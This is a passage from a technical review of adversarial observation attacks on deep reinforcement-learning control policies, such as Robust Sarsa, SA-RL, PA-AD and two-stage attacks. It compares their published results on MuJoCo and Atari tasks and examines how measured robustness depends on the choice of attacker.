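3. Compute the robustness penalty. For each recorded action, find the largest squared change in the critic's estimate when the action moves slightly and the state stays the same. Add these up and multiply by a weight λ.
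4. Update the critic to reduce the sum of the loss and the penalty, then repeat with a new batch.
5. Use the finished critic in the corrected gradient attack on Q(s₀, π(ŝ)).

Minimising the temporal-difference loss makes the critic's estimates for consecutive steps consistent with the rewards. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the next state and action is 50, the target for the current pair is 50.5. An estimate of 52 is off by 1.5, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the loss. The policy is frozen, so it doesn't change while the critic learns, as it would in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues found that a single Q-network was enough in most settings.

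If actions run from 0 to 1, the penalty might cover actions within 0.05 in each direction. In the worked example, this range includes the false dip. From a = 1.2, the true value changes by at most 0.0225 within the range, while the faulty critic's estimate falls by 0.46. The largest squared change is over 400 times what it would be with the true Q-values, so removing the dip would greatly reduce the penalty.

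The largest change is hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues use a convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on it and reduce that bound instead. They start with a range of zero and widen it gradually during training.

The penalty can also flatten real differences between actions. Reducing every slope by the same factor would not affect the attack, which uses only the slopes' signs, but a strong penalty might remove small, real differences along with the false ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore train critics with several values of λ and report the attack with the lowest return.

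The critic's training data may also contain little information about how value depends on the action. A PPO policy samples its actions, so the data include a range of actions for similar states, and the critic can learn which ones lead to higher rewards. But a deterministic policy run without added noise takes only one action in each state. Many different slopes would then fit the data equally well, and the penalty would favour the flattest. Adding a little noise to the recorded actions would avoid this.

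Even with varied actions, the data come from episodes without an attack. A successful attack can push a robot into postures that are missing from the data, where the critic's estimates may be poor. The attacker could collect more unattacked episodes that start from those postures. The Q-values would still be estimates of the return when observations are accurate from the next step onwards, which is a separate limitation of the attack.

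An attacker with a trained critic needs only the policy and the current observation to compute a perturbation. Xiong and colleagues therefore train a defence without letting a robot fall. They record observations from normal operation, apply the Q-value attack to the recordings and train a second network to restore the originals. They note that for policies trained with PPO, the attacker can learn the Q-function separately, also without running the policy under attack.

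Zhang and colleagues also combine Robust Sarsa with MAD by minimising a weighted sum of the critic's estimate and the negative of the MAD loss. This favours actions that are both low in value and far from the original. Q-values are often much larger than the MAD loss, so the weight on the critic's estimate may have to be small to balance the two, although Zhang and colleagues write that it is typically close to 1. They try several weights and report the lowest return.

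### How much the penalty helps

Zhang and colleagues ran the Sarsa attack, with and without the robustness penalty, against the same policies. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. Humanoid is a simulated human figure with 376 state coordinates.

| Policy | No attack | Sarsa without penalty | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 2,757 | 779 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO (sampling) | 3,523 | 3,643 | 1,403 |
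| Hopper, SA-PPO (convex) | 3,704 | 3,015 | 1,236 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 2,225 | 914 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO (sampling) | 4,912 | 4,777 | 2,606 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO (convex) | 4,487 | 3,701 | 2,168 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 716 | 1,036 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO (sampling) | 6,624 | 6,115 | 6,201 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO (convex) | 6,401 | 6,241 | 4,707 |

The penalty makes the attack stronger in seven of the nine cases, often by a wide margin. For the ordinary PPO policy on Hopper, the attack without the penalty leaves a return of 2,757, which is not clearly lower than the 2,915 under random noise. With the penalty, the return falls to 779. A researcher who trained a separate critic without the penalty would have concluded that this policy was fairly robust.

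The ordinary PPO policy on Humanoid is the clear exception, with a return of 716 without the penalty and 1,036 with it. The gap is about five standard errors, so variation between episodes probably doesn't explain it. The penalty may have removed real differences between actions, or one critic may have trained better than the other. The lowest return for this policy in the paper's main results is 884, from the combination of Robust Sarsa and MAD, so the 716 in this comparison is a tighter upper bound on the worst-case return.

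The results for DDPG are more mixed, with the penalty clearly strengthening the attack in five of ten comparisons. On the inverted pendulum, the attack without the penalty left the ordinary policy's return at the maximum of 1,000, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 92. The other four clear cases were both Ant policies, the ordinary Hopper policy and the SA-DDPG policy for Walker2d. In the remaining five comparisons, the two returns were equal or differed by less than two standard errors.

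The comparison may overstate the effect of the penalty. The Robust Sarsa figures are the lowest from several values of λ, each of which requires training another critic. The paper doesn't report a similar search among critics trained without the penalty. Some of the gap could come from having more attempts, though that probably doesn't explain a drop from 2,757 to 779. An attacker who includes λ = 0 among the values gets the lower of the two figures in every row.

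The paper also lists two different perturbation budgets for Hopper, ε = 0.075 in the main PPO results and ε = 0.05 in the comparison of the two Sarsa attacks. The Robust Sarsa returns are identical in both, and the paper describes them as the same results, so one of the budgets is probably a misprint. If the attack without the penalty used 0.05 and Robust Sarsa used 0.075, part of the difference on Hopper would come from the larger budget. The Walker2d results don't have this problem, and there too the penalty lowers the ordinary policy's return by more than half.

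### A single-step version from 2026

The attack in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that lowers the critic's estimate in one step is called FGM_QAC. It targets SAC, which trains both a policy and a critic for Q-values, so the attacker doesn't need to train a new one. If q is the critic and μ(x) the mean action for observation x, the perturbed observation is

x′ = x − η g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of q(x, μ(x)) through μ(x) only.

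Here η is the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation. The code uses a stop-gradient, which treats the critic's copy of x as a constant. This removes the unwanted state term from the gradient and gives the corrected form. An iterated attack would also have to keep the critic's input at the original observation, because otherwise, after the first step, the critic would receive the perturbed observation as if it were the true state.

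A single step from the true state is fast, but it has the weakness described above for policies at the critic's peak. SAC also trains its policy to choose actions with high Q-values, so the slope at the mean action may be small. Dividing the gradient by its length makes the perturbation full-sized however small the slope is, but the direction may still be poor, especially if several action coordinates matter and the value falls much faster in another direction.

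The paper uses FGM_QAC both to train and to test SAC policies on HalfCheetah. It adapts the size of each perturbation to the state, to keep training difficult but possible. In every state, the attack should leave a fraction α of the gap between the best achievable return without an attack and the best achievable return under the worst attack. A second critic estimates the return for different perturbation sizes, and the attack uses these estimates to set the size. The paper mainly compares the resulting policies with policies trained under perturbations of constant or random size.

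After 30 million training steps, the policy with α = 0.6 did better than these alternatives at most perturbation sizes. Policies trained at a constant perturbation size did well mainly near that size, where they sometimes did slightly better than the α = 0.6 policy. The tests used three training runs per method, with 20 episodes at each evaluation.

The paper repeats the comparison with two other attacks and reports a similar pattern. One moves the observation in a random direction. The other, FGM_C, picks a random target action within 0.00005 of the policy's own action and takes one gradient step towards it. The offset avoids the MAD attack's zero gradient, because the distance to the target has a nonzero gradient even at the true state. But because the target is random, the change in action may be harmless.

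All three attacks take a single step, and only FGM_QAC uses Q-values. The results support adapting the perturbation size during training, but they are therefore weaker evidence of how the policies would perform against an iterated attack or a critic trained specifically to attack them.

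## How far is a state-by-state attack from the worst possible one?

An attacker with an exact critic and a perfect search can still miss the worst attack, because the ordinary Q-value is the expected return if observations are accurate from the next step onwards. The optimal adversary also accounts for its own later attacks. Finding that adversary for a fixed policy without memory is a standard reinforcement-learning problem. For most tasks this problem is impractical to solve exactly, so researchers train attackers to approximate the optimal adversary. These trained attackers often do far more damage than state-by-state attacks, but they sometimes fail completely.

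Suppose a policy in state s₀ would choose action A, which gives no immediate reward but leads to state s₁. There the policy normally takes an action worth 10, but if the attacker perturbs the observation, the policy takes one worth 0. The alternative in s₀ is action B, which ends the episode with a reward of 6. Rewards are not discounted.

| Attacker | In s₀ | In s₁ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Policy takes A | Policy earns 10 | 10 |
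| Q-minimising | Forces B | Never reached | 6 |
| Far-sighted | Allows A | Forces the action worth 0 | 0 |

The Q-minimising attacker forces B in s₀ because Q(s₀, B) = 6 is lower than Q(s₀, A) = 10. It would also attack in s₁, but forcing B keeps the policy from getting there. More gradient steps, more starts or a better critic would not help, because the Q-values are already exact and the search has found their minimum. The MAD attack also forces B, because B differs from A.

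*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that four kinds of attack can miss the worst case in this way: lowering the probability of the best action, raising the probability of the worst, minimising the Q-value and maximising the change in action. Its counterexample for Q-values has the same structure as the one above. Qiaoben and colleagues describe a grid world where the routes to the reward and the penalty share a move. An attack that discourages this move keeps the agent away from both.

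### The optimal adversary and its Bellman equation

From the attacker's point of view, a fixed policy is just part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues used this in 2020 to define a new Markov decision process in which the attacker is the one who acts. The state is still the true state s, and the attacker's action is the observation ŝ that it shows the policy. The next state is s′ with probability

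Σ_a π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a),

and the attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's. A large penalty for any ŝ outside B(s) enforces the budget. The best strategy in this process is the optimal adversary, and standard theory guarantees that a single adversary is the worst for the policy from every state at once.

If the policy has a memory, the attacker's state has to include the contents of that memory. When Zhang and colleagues attacked recurrent policies in 2021, they gave the adversary a recurrent network too.

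The value of the policy under the optimal adversary satisfies the Bellman equation

V*(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) ( R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′) ).

If we replaced V*(s′) on the right with the ordinary state value V(s′), the attacker would be minimising the ordinary Q-value. The two state values differ only in whether the policy will still be under attack in s′.

One can solve the equation by guessing a value for every state, computing the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. This works because the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most D in any state. For a given ŝ, the rewards are the same in both calculations and the probabilities sum to 1, so the results differ by at most γD. Taking the minimum over the same set of observations cannot increase this difference. After k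 updates the guesses differ by at most γᵏD, so every starting guess converges to the same solution. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 updates to guarantee that the error is at most 1% of its initial size.

In the example, suppose the initial guess is the policy's value without an attack, which is 10 in both states. The first update gives 0 for s₁ and min(10, 6) = 6 for s₀, so the minimum matches the Q-minimising attacker's choice. The second update uses the new value of s₁ and gives min(0, 6) = 0 for s₀. In general, k updates from this starting point give the value under the worst attack that lasts k steps and then stops.

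An exact Q-minimising attack cannot raise the expected return, because it is one round of policy improvement for the attacker, starting from no attack. The attacker could do further rounds by estimating the policy's Q-values under the current attack, switching to an attack that minimises them, and repeating. With exact estimates and a finite number of states and actions, this leads to the optimal adversary.

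In practice, the attacker would have to collect data for these estimates carefully. In the example, the first attack always forces B, so the attacked policy never visits s₁. A critic trained only on those episodes would not learn that s₁ has become worthless, so the attacker would sometimes have to leave s₀ unattacked.

Even an exact solution might not minimise the return that papers usually report, because the Bellman equation discounts later rewards, while most tests simply add up the rewards over up to 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, an adversary would rather take away 5 points now than 10 points in 100 steps, because the later loss counts as only 3.7.

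### Training the adversary directly

Exact calculation is practical for small problems such as the grid world with traps, but not for a robot with continuous observations. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues instead trained a neural network to play the adversary:

1. The adversary network receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation.
2. The attacker adds the perturbation to s and clips the result to B(s).
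3. The policy acts on this observation and collects a reward r.
4. The adversary receives −r, and PPO updates its network to increase its total reward.

The method, which later papers call SA-RL, only needs to run the policy, not compute its gradients. It trains on episodes in which the policy is under attack throughout, so it can learn that allowing A now makes a worse outcome possible later.

The table below compares it with two state-by-state attacks on ordinary PPO and SA-PPO policies. The last column shows results for PA-AD. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduced that attack and also repeats the earlier figures. All figures are averages over 50 episodes.

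| Policy | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
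| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

SA-RL reduces the return more than Robust Sarsa in every row, though only slightly more for SA-PPO on Hopper. The gap between a state-by-state attack and the worst case can be very large. For the SA-PPO policy on Ant, Robust Sarsa reduces the return by about a fifth, while PA-AD makes the robot walk backwards.

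It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from looking ahead, because SA-RL also searches differently from Robust Sarsa and had more attempts. For each policy, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries with different settings and reported the lowest return, compared with 30 critics for Robust Sarsa. A cleaner test would train the same attacker twice, once with the attack continuing in later steps and once with the policy receiving accurate observations from the next step onwards.

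### PA-AD: learning what the policy should be made to do

SA-RL must learn a value for every coordinate of the observation, which means 111 numbers per step for Ant and 28,224 for a typical Atari game, although Ant has only eight action coordinates and an Atari game at most 18 actions. PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director) therefore splits the attack into two parts. A network called the director receives the true state and outputs a target change in the policy's behaviour. A gradient attack, called the actor, then searches B(s) for an observation that causes this change. The director's reward is the negative of the policy's, as in SA-RL.

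The director's output depends on the type of policy. For a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action, such as a DQN, the director chooses a target action, and the actor raises that action's score relative to the highest score among the other actions. For a policy that samples from a finite list of actions, the director outputs a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as it can in that direction. For continuous control, the director outputs a target action â, and the actor minimises ‖π(ŝ) − â‖.

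In theory, the attacker loses nothing by pushing the action probabilities as far as possible. If later attacks stay the same, the expected return is linear in the current action probabilities, so if moving them part of the way in some direction lowers the return, moving them further lowers it more. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* uses a version of this argument to prove that the best possible director gives an optimal adversary.

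The proof assumes that the actor solves its part of the problem exactly. Against ordinary policies, the published attack uses a single FGSM step, which can miss the target action. But the director can learn to avoid targets that this step rarely reaches, because its reward depends on what the policy actually does, while a Q-minimising attacker gets no such feedback.

PA-AD also starts from a better position than SA-RL. Even before training, it pushes the policy's behaviour as far as possible in some direction, much like the MAD attack, whereas SA-RL starts with something close to random noise.

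The advantage is clearest on Atari. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes for ordinary DQN policies. "Away from best" is a single FGSM step that lowers the best action's probability. "Towards worst" is the attack of Pattanaik and colleagues. Both it and MAD use ten steps.

| Game | No attack | Away from best | Towards worst | MAD | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
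| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |

The perturbation budgets are tiny. On Pong, ε is 0.0002, or about a twentieth of one brightness level, and PA-AD still makes the policy lose every point. Rounding the frames to 8-bit pixels would remove these perturbations, so the results measure the network's sensitivity more than the threat to a policy that uses a real camera.

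On Seaquest, a state-by-state attack did about as well as a far-sighted one. A ten-step momentum version of the "away from best" attack left the agent with a score of 2,337, which is within sampling error of the 2,304 under PA-AD.

In a later test in the same paper, every attack uses 30 steps of PGD, so the attacks differ mainly in what they try to make the policy do. The target, a DQN trained with RADIAL to resist perturbations, scores 39,102 on RoadRunner without an attack. With ε = 3/255, the "away from best" attack lowers the score to 9,808 and PA-AD lowers it to 1,366. Under the "towards worst" attack the score is 39,866, even though random noise lowers it to 23,766. The "towards worst" attack may fail because no perturbation within the budget can make the policy choose the worst action.

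The gap disappears when the attacker can change almost none of the policy's actions. On BankHeist with ε = 1/255, a proof shows that the attacker can't change over 98% of the SA-DQN policy's actions, and PA-AD leaves the score at 1,237, the same as without an attack.

### The two-stage attack

Qiaoben and colleagues first use reinforcement learning to train a deceptive policy π⁻ that earns as little reward as possible when it acts directly in the environment. Then, at each state during testing, they use a gradient attack to search B(s) for an observation ŝ that minimises the divergence between π(· | ŝ) and π⁻(· | s). The first stage doesn't involve the policy under attack, so one deceptive policy can be used to attack every policy trained on the same task. On Atari, the deceptive policy takes a million steps to train, compared with 10 to 40 million for the policies under attack.

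Qiaoben and colleagues distinguish the two-stage attack from Q-minimising attacks by what the attacker assumes about the attacked policy. A Q-minimising attacker assumes it will perform about as well as the original, which they call pessimistic because it assumes the attack has little effect. The two-stage attacker assumes it will perform about as badly as π⁻, which they call optimistic.

In the example, the optimistic assumption gives the right answer. The deceptive policy takes A and then the action worth 0, so the attacker allows A and forces the bad action in s₁. If the budget were too small to change the action in s₁, the deceptive policy would still take A, because the budget doesn't constrain it. The attacker would then allow A and fail in s₁, leaving a return of 10, whereas the Q-minimiser would leave 6. Solving the Bellman equation avoids both errors because it considers only observations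 in B(s).

Qiaoben and colleagues prove that their attack beats a given alternative if it can bring the policy's action probabilities close enough to those of π⁻. A small budget often won't allow that, so the experiments are a better guide. They tested the PPO policies that Zhang and colleagues had released and reran the earlier attacks:

| Task | ε | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | Two-stage |
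|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 1,869 | 2,808 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 902 | 1,299 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | 1,799 | 339 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | 1,648 | 413 | −493 | −841 |

The two-stage attack leaves the lowest return on three of the four tasks. These results use the median of five deceptive policies rather than the best, so they don't depend on a single lucky policy. On the fourth task, HalfCheetah, SA-RL leaves a lower return than either the two-stage attack or PA-AD.

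Some of the margins depend on how well the rival attacks were tuned. Robust Sarsa leaves 2,808 on Hopper here but 794 in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, and the slightly smaller budget probably doesn't explain such a large difference. SA-RL leaves −493 on Ant here but −872 in the original paper. That is slightly below the two-stage attack's −841, so the two-stage attack has no advantage on Ant over the best published SA-RL result. The Walker2d results can't be compared between the papers because Zhang and colleagues used ε = 0.05.

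On Atari, Qiaoben and colleagues compare only with state-by-state attacks. The PGD version of the two-stage attack reduces DQN's score to at most 14 points on Qbert, SpaceInvaders and BeamRider, whereas the lowest scores under any of the other attacks are 158, 80 and 134 respectively.

### When the learned attacker is the weaker one

A gradient attack on one state takes little compute and little tuning, while a learned adversary has to be trained by reinforcement learning, which can fail as it can on any other task. In the Atari experiments, the learned adversary SA-RL had barely lowered the score on Boxing, Pong, Freeway or RoadRunner after five million frames of training, and it left Alien slightly above its unattacked score. A single FGSM step lowered the score far more in all seven games. In theory SA-RL can represent the optimal adversary, but its network has to find useful values for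 thousands of pixels by trial and error. More training might have helped, since SA-RL was trained for only as many steps as PA-AD in this comparison.

Training an attacker can also fail on low-dimensional tasks. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports a search over 216 combinations of training settings for an attacker on the ordinary Walker2d policy, which earns 4,472 without an attack. With SA-RL, only one combination brought the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. A tester who tried ten combinations at random would have less than a 5% chance of including the successful one. Without that combination, the policy would look almost immune, even though Robust Sarsa lowers its return to 1,336.

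PA-AD was less sensitive to the settings. About 10% of the setting combinations lowered the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. Ten randomly chosen combinations would include at least one of these about 89% of the time, but a tester who trained only one PA-AD attacker would probably get a weak one.

Training one SA-RL adversary for Walker2d took 1.92 hours on a single graphics processor, and training one PA-AD attacker took 1.46 hours. At that rate, trying all 216 combinations for SA-RL would take about 17 days for one policy at one budget.

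Even a thorough search doesn't guarantee that the learned attacker will be the strongest. In their full 2021 results, Zhang and colleagues compare SA-RL with Robust Sarsa on 28 policies, and Robust Sarsa reduces the return more on five of them. Only one of the five differences exceeds two standard errors. Four of the five policies were trained with ATLA, which trains a policy alongside an SA-RL adversary, so they may have learned to resist that kind of attacker in particular.

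Even a large search can miss a much stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues tried hundreds of attackers on one of these ATLA policies, for Walker2d, and the lowest return they found was 3,239, under Robust Sarsa, compared with 3,663 under the best SA-RL adversary. PA-AD later lowered the return to 1,224.

PA-AD can also miss stronger attacks. Its developers trained a Hopper policy alongside a PA-AD attacker, and in their tests PA-AD reduced that policy's return to 2,521, while SA-RL reduced it to 1,529. PA-AD was also clearly weaker on the ordinary HalfCheetah policy, trained against neither attacker, where it reduced the return to −356 and SA-RL reduced it to −660. Both methods would find the optimal adversary if their training were perfect.

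These head-to-head results all date from 2021, so they don't show which attacker would be stronger against policies trained with newer methods.

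## How much does measured robustness depend on the attacker?

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, one PPO policy for Walker2d kept 97% of its return under one attack and 20% under another with the same budget. Changing the attacker can also change which of two policies looks more robust. Comparisons published in 2025, with newer training methods and more attackers, show both effects.

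### Five attacks on the same policies

Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and SA-PPO policies for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, froze them and ran each for 50 episodes under each of five attacks. The attacks were random noise, the critic attack on V(ŝ), MAD, Robust Sarsa (RS) and a combination of RS and MAD. The table gives average returns.

| Policy | No attack | Critic | Noise | MAD | RS | RS + MAD |
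|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 1,799 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO (sampling) | 3,523 | 3,666 | 3,080 | 2,997 | 1,403 | 1,415 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO (convex) | 3,704 | 3,698 | 3,709 | 3,443 | 1,236 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 4,589 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO (sampling) | 4,912 | 5,019 | 4,895 | 4,756 | 2,606 | 2,468 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO (convex) | 4,487 | 4,572 | 4,475 | 4,343 | 2,168 | 2,076 |
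| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 5,495 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO (sampling) | 6,624 | 6,587 | 6,614 | 6,586 | 6,201 | 6,074 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO (convex) | 6,401 | 6,398 | 6,208 | 6,380 | 4,707 | 4,690 |

The ordinary Walker2d policy shows almost no weakness under noise, the critic attack or MAD, but Robust Sarsa cuts its return by four fifths.

An attack that works on one task may do almost nothing on another. MAD removes 78% of the ordinary policy's return on Humanoid, about half on Hopper and 3% on Walker2d. A tester who trusted MAD because of its Humanoid result would be wrong to rely on it for Walker2d.

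The critic attack sometimes helps the policy. It raises the return of the sampling version of SA-PPO on Walker2d from 4,912 to 5,019, a gap of almost four standard errors. This can happen because a low V(ŝ) doesn't imply a bad action in the true state. The critic attack can be the strongest of the five against DDPG, whose critic estimates Q-values. It reduces the return of the sampling version of SA-DDPG on Walker2d to 1,210, compared with 2,224 under Robust Sarsa.

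Combining two attacks can also produce a weaker attack than using the better one alone. The ordinary DDPG policy for Hopper earns a return of 606 under Robust Sarsa but 2,056 under Robust Sarsa combined with MAD, even though Zhang and colleagues tried several weights for the two losses.

### Reversals in the ranking

On Hopper, the ranking of the convex and sampling versions of SA-PPO depends on the attack. The convex version scores 447 points higher under MAD but 168 points lower under Robust Sarsa. The ± values in the MAD scores (3,443 ± 467 and 2,997 ± 786) are standard deviations between single episodes, so their heavy overlap doesn't rule out a difference in means. The standard error of the difference is about 129 points under MAD and 11 under Robust Sarsa, so the two gaps are about 3.5 and 16 standard errors.

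The spread between episodes can't show whether the result holds for the two training methods, because each row of the table describes a single trained policy and PPO can produce quite different policies from one training run to the next. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times for each method, but for those policies they plot only the unattacked return and the lowest attacked return. The plots support their claim that SA-PPO's lowest attacked return is usually higher than PPO's, but they don't show how often MAD and Robust Sarsa would rank the two versions of SA-PPO differently.

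Policies that score about the same under some attacks can also differ widely under another. On Walker2d, the rewards of ordinary PPO and the convex version of SA-PPO are within 3% of each other under noise, the critic attack and MAD, with PPO slightly ahead each time. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, SA-PPO earns more than twice as much reward as PPO.

The inverted pendulum has the most striking reversal. These are the results for the ordinary DDPG policy and the sampling version of SA-DDPG:

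| Attack | DDPG | SA-DDPG (sampling) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noise | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Critic | 1,000 | 423 |
| MAD | 1,000 | 733 |
| RS + MAD | 1,000 | 724 |
| RS | 92 | 832 |

When the last row is included, the ordinary policy has a lower minimum than the defended one, 92 against 423. The other rows alone would suggest that the defence had damaged a perfectly robust policy. Every gap in the table is more than six standard errors. Zhang and colleagues trained 11 policies with each method and chose the one whose lowest attacked return was the median, so an unusually good or bad training run is less likely to explain these results than the PPO results.

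### Training against one attack loss

Such gaps can arise when a defence reduces the quantity one attack maximises without reducing the harm another can do. For example, SA-PPO's training penalises the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action distributions at s and at any observation in B(s), and MAD searches for this same maximum. Testing SA-PPO with MAD therefore measures how well training reduced that divergence. On Hopper, the convex version keeps 93% of its return under MAD but 33% under Robust Sarsa.

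Suppose a policy controls two motors, and only the second affects balance. Within the budget, an attacker can change either the first motor's command by 1 or the second's by 0.4, but not both. If the MAD loss is half the squared change, it is 0.5 for the first change and 0.08 for the second. The MAD attack therefore changes the first command and the robot stays up, whereas an attack with an accurate critic changes the second and the robot falls.

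If training penalises the largest MAD loss, it makes the policy less sensitive in the first motor until the attacker can change that command by only 0.4. The largest loss has then dropped by 84%, but the attacker can still make the robot fall by changing the second motor's command by 0.4. Training would begin to protect the second motor only if it continued past this point.

If the penalty were zero, no observation attack would work, because the policy would behave identically across B(s). Training leaves the penalty well above zero, because the policy also has to respond to real changes in its state.

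Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a different pattern in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*. They attacked policies trained with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, on three simulated driving tasks. They then trained the policies for another five million steps under 50-step PGD and attacked them again. The tests used eight attacks, including momentum variants of FGSM and PGD, with ε = 0.1. The table gives average rewards on Circle, where a car must follow a circular path. Before the extra training, the policy earned 42.1 without an attack.

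| Attack | Before PGD training | After PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 steps | 41.4 | 39.9 |
| FGSM | 40.9 | 38.5 |
| TPGD, 50 steps | 33.9 | 38.1 |
| DAPGD, 50 steps | 33.4 | 38.0 |

The trained policy scores lower than the original under PGD, the attack it trained against, and higher under two attacks not used in training. These differences all far exceed the spread between the three test runs, which is at most 0.1. PGD removed less than 2% of the original policy's reward, so training could recover little. The lower score under PGD may reflect a general loss of performance, but Duan and colleagues don't report the trained policy's unattacked reward. On their other two tasks, the trained policy scores higher than the original under both PGD and DAPGD.

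The PGD attack is probably weak because its gradient is noisy. It samples one action at the true observation and one at the perturbed observation, then follows the gradient of their squared difference. Close to the true state, most of this difference is sampling noise. The attack draws new samples at every step, which can reverse the gradient's direction, so the steps partly cancel. This would explain why a single FGSM step lowers the average reward more than 50-step PGD on all three tasks, though on Button, where the car has to reach and press buttons, the gap is within the spread between runs.

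DAPGD, the paper's own attack, avoids the noise by comparing whole action distributions. Its loss is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. For two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance Σ, it equals

⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂),

which is a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An attack that follows only the signs of the gradient takes the same steps with either loss. If the covariance doesn't depend on the observation, DAPGD is therefore MAD with a small random start. Duan and colleagues report that the Bhattacharyya distance gave stronger attacks than the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This would require a covariance that varies with the observation, or it could be due to chance.

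DAPGD reportedly reduces the reward of the original policies by an average of 18.67% more than the next-best attack. The margin varies widely by task, from about 5% on Circle and 6.5% on the navigation task Goal to 45% on Button. The next-best attack on all three is TPGD, which normally uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its loss, so the close results on Circle and Goal are not surprising.

### Misleading critics and gradients

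A defence can also cause gradient masking or distort the critic that the attacker uses. Harmful perturbations then become harder to find, but they still exist.

Zhang and colleagues trained some DDPG policies with an attack on half of the training steps. The Hopper policy's return was 2,694 without an attack, 1,789 when the attacker used the policy's own critic, and 41 when the attacker used a critic from Robust Sarsa. Both attacks follow the gradient of an estimated Q-value through the same frozen policy, so the gap of over 1,700 points between them comes from the critic.

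Adversarial training could have damaged the policy's own critic through the replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which DDPG learns. If the buffer records the perturbed observation ŝ with the reward earned in the true state s, the critic learns to associate ŝ with an outcome that belongs to s, which makes its estimates for nearby states less distinct. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, and the ordinary Hopper policy's critic also produced a weak attack, which left a reward of 2,504, compared with 606 under Robust Sarsa.

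Comparing an attack with random noise can reveal that the attack's search has failed. On Hopper, noise lowers the return of the sampling version of SA-PPO to 3,080, while the critic attack leaves it at 3,666. The noise has the same budget and no information about the policy, so the critic attack must be following a poor direction, and its result is almost no evidence of how robust the policy is.

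Training can also have the opposite effect and give the attacker a better critic. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) introduced VALT, which trains SAC policies without running a separate adversary in the environment. Unlike an ordinary critic, VALT's critic estimates the return if an attacker keeps choosing bad observations, so an attack that minimises this estimate one state at a time takes later attacks into account.

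On HalfCheetah, a gradient attack on a VALT policy through the policy's own critic leaves a return of 4,647, lower than the 5,216 to 5,707 left by four adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. Nakanishi and colleagues attribute the strength of this attack to the critic's estimate of long-term returns. Against an ordinary SAC policy, the same kind of attack leaves 3,424, while the strongest trained adversary leaves −51. A comparison based only on the gradient attack would make the SAC policy look far more robust than it is and would understate VALT's advantage.

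### Policies that never learned the task

A low return under attack can mean that the policy is fragile or that it never worked. The PPO policies that Zhang and colleagues trained under the critic attack performed almost as badly without an attack as with one. On Walker2d, the policies attacked on half and on all of their training steps earned unattacked returns of −11 and −113, compared with 4,620 for ordinary PPO. On Humanoid, they earned 234 and 141, compared with 5,271.

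For these policies, the share of the return that survives an attack is meaningless. The Hopper results show why:

| Hopper policy | No attack | Lowest of five attacks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 23% |
| PPO, attacked on half of training steps | 174 | 42 | 24% |
| PPO, attacked on all training steps | 6.1 | 3.6 | 59% |
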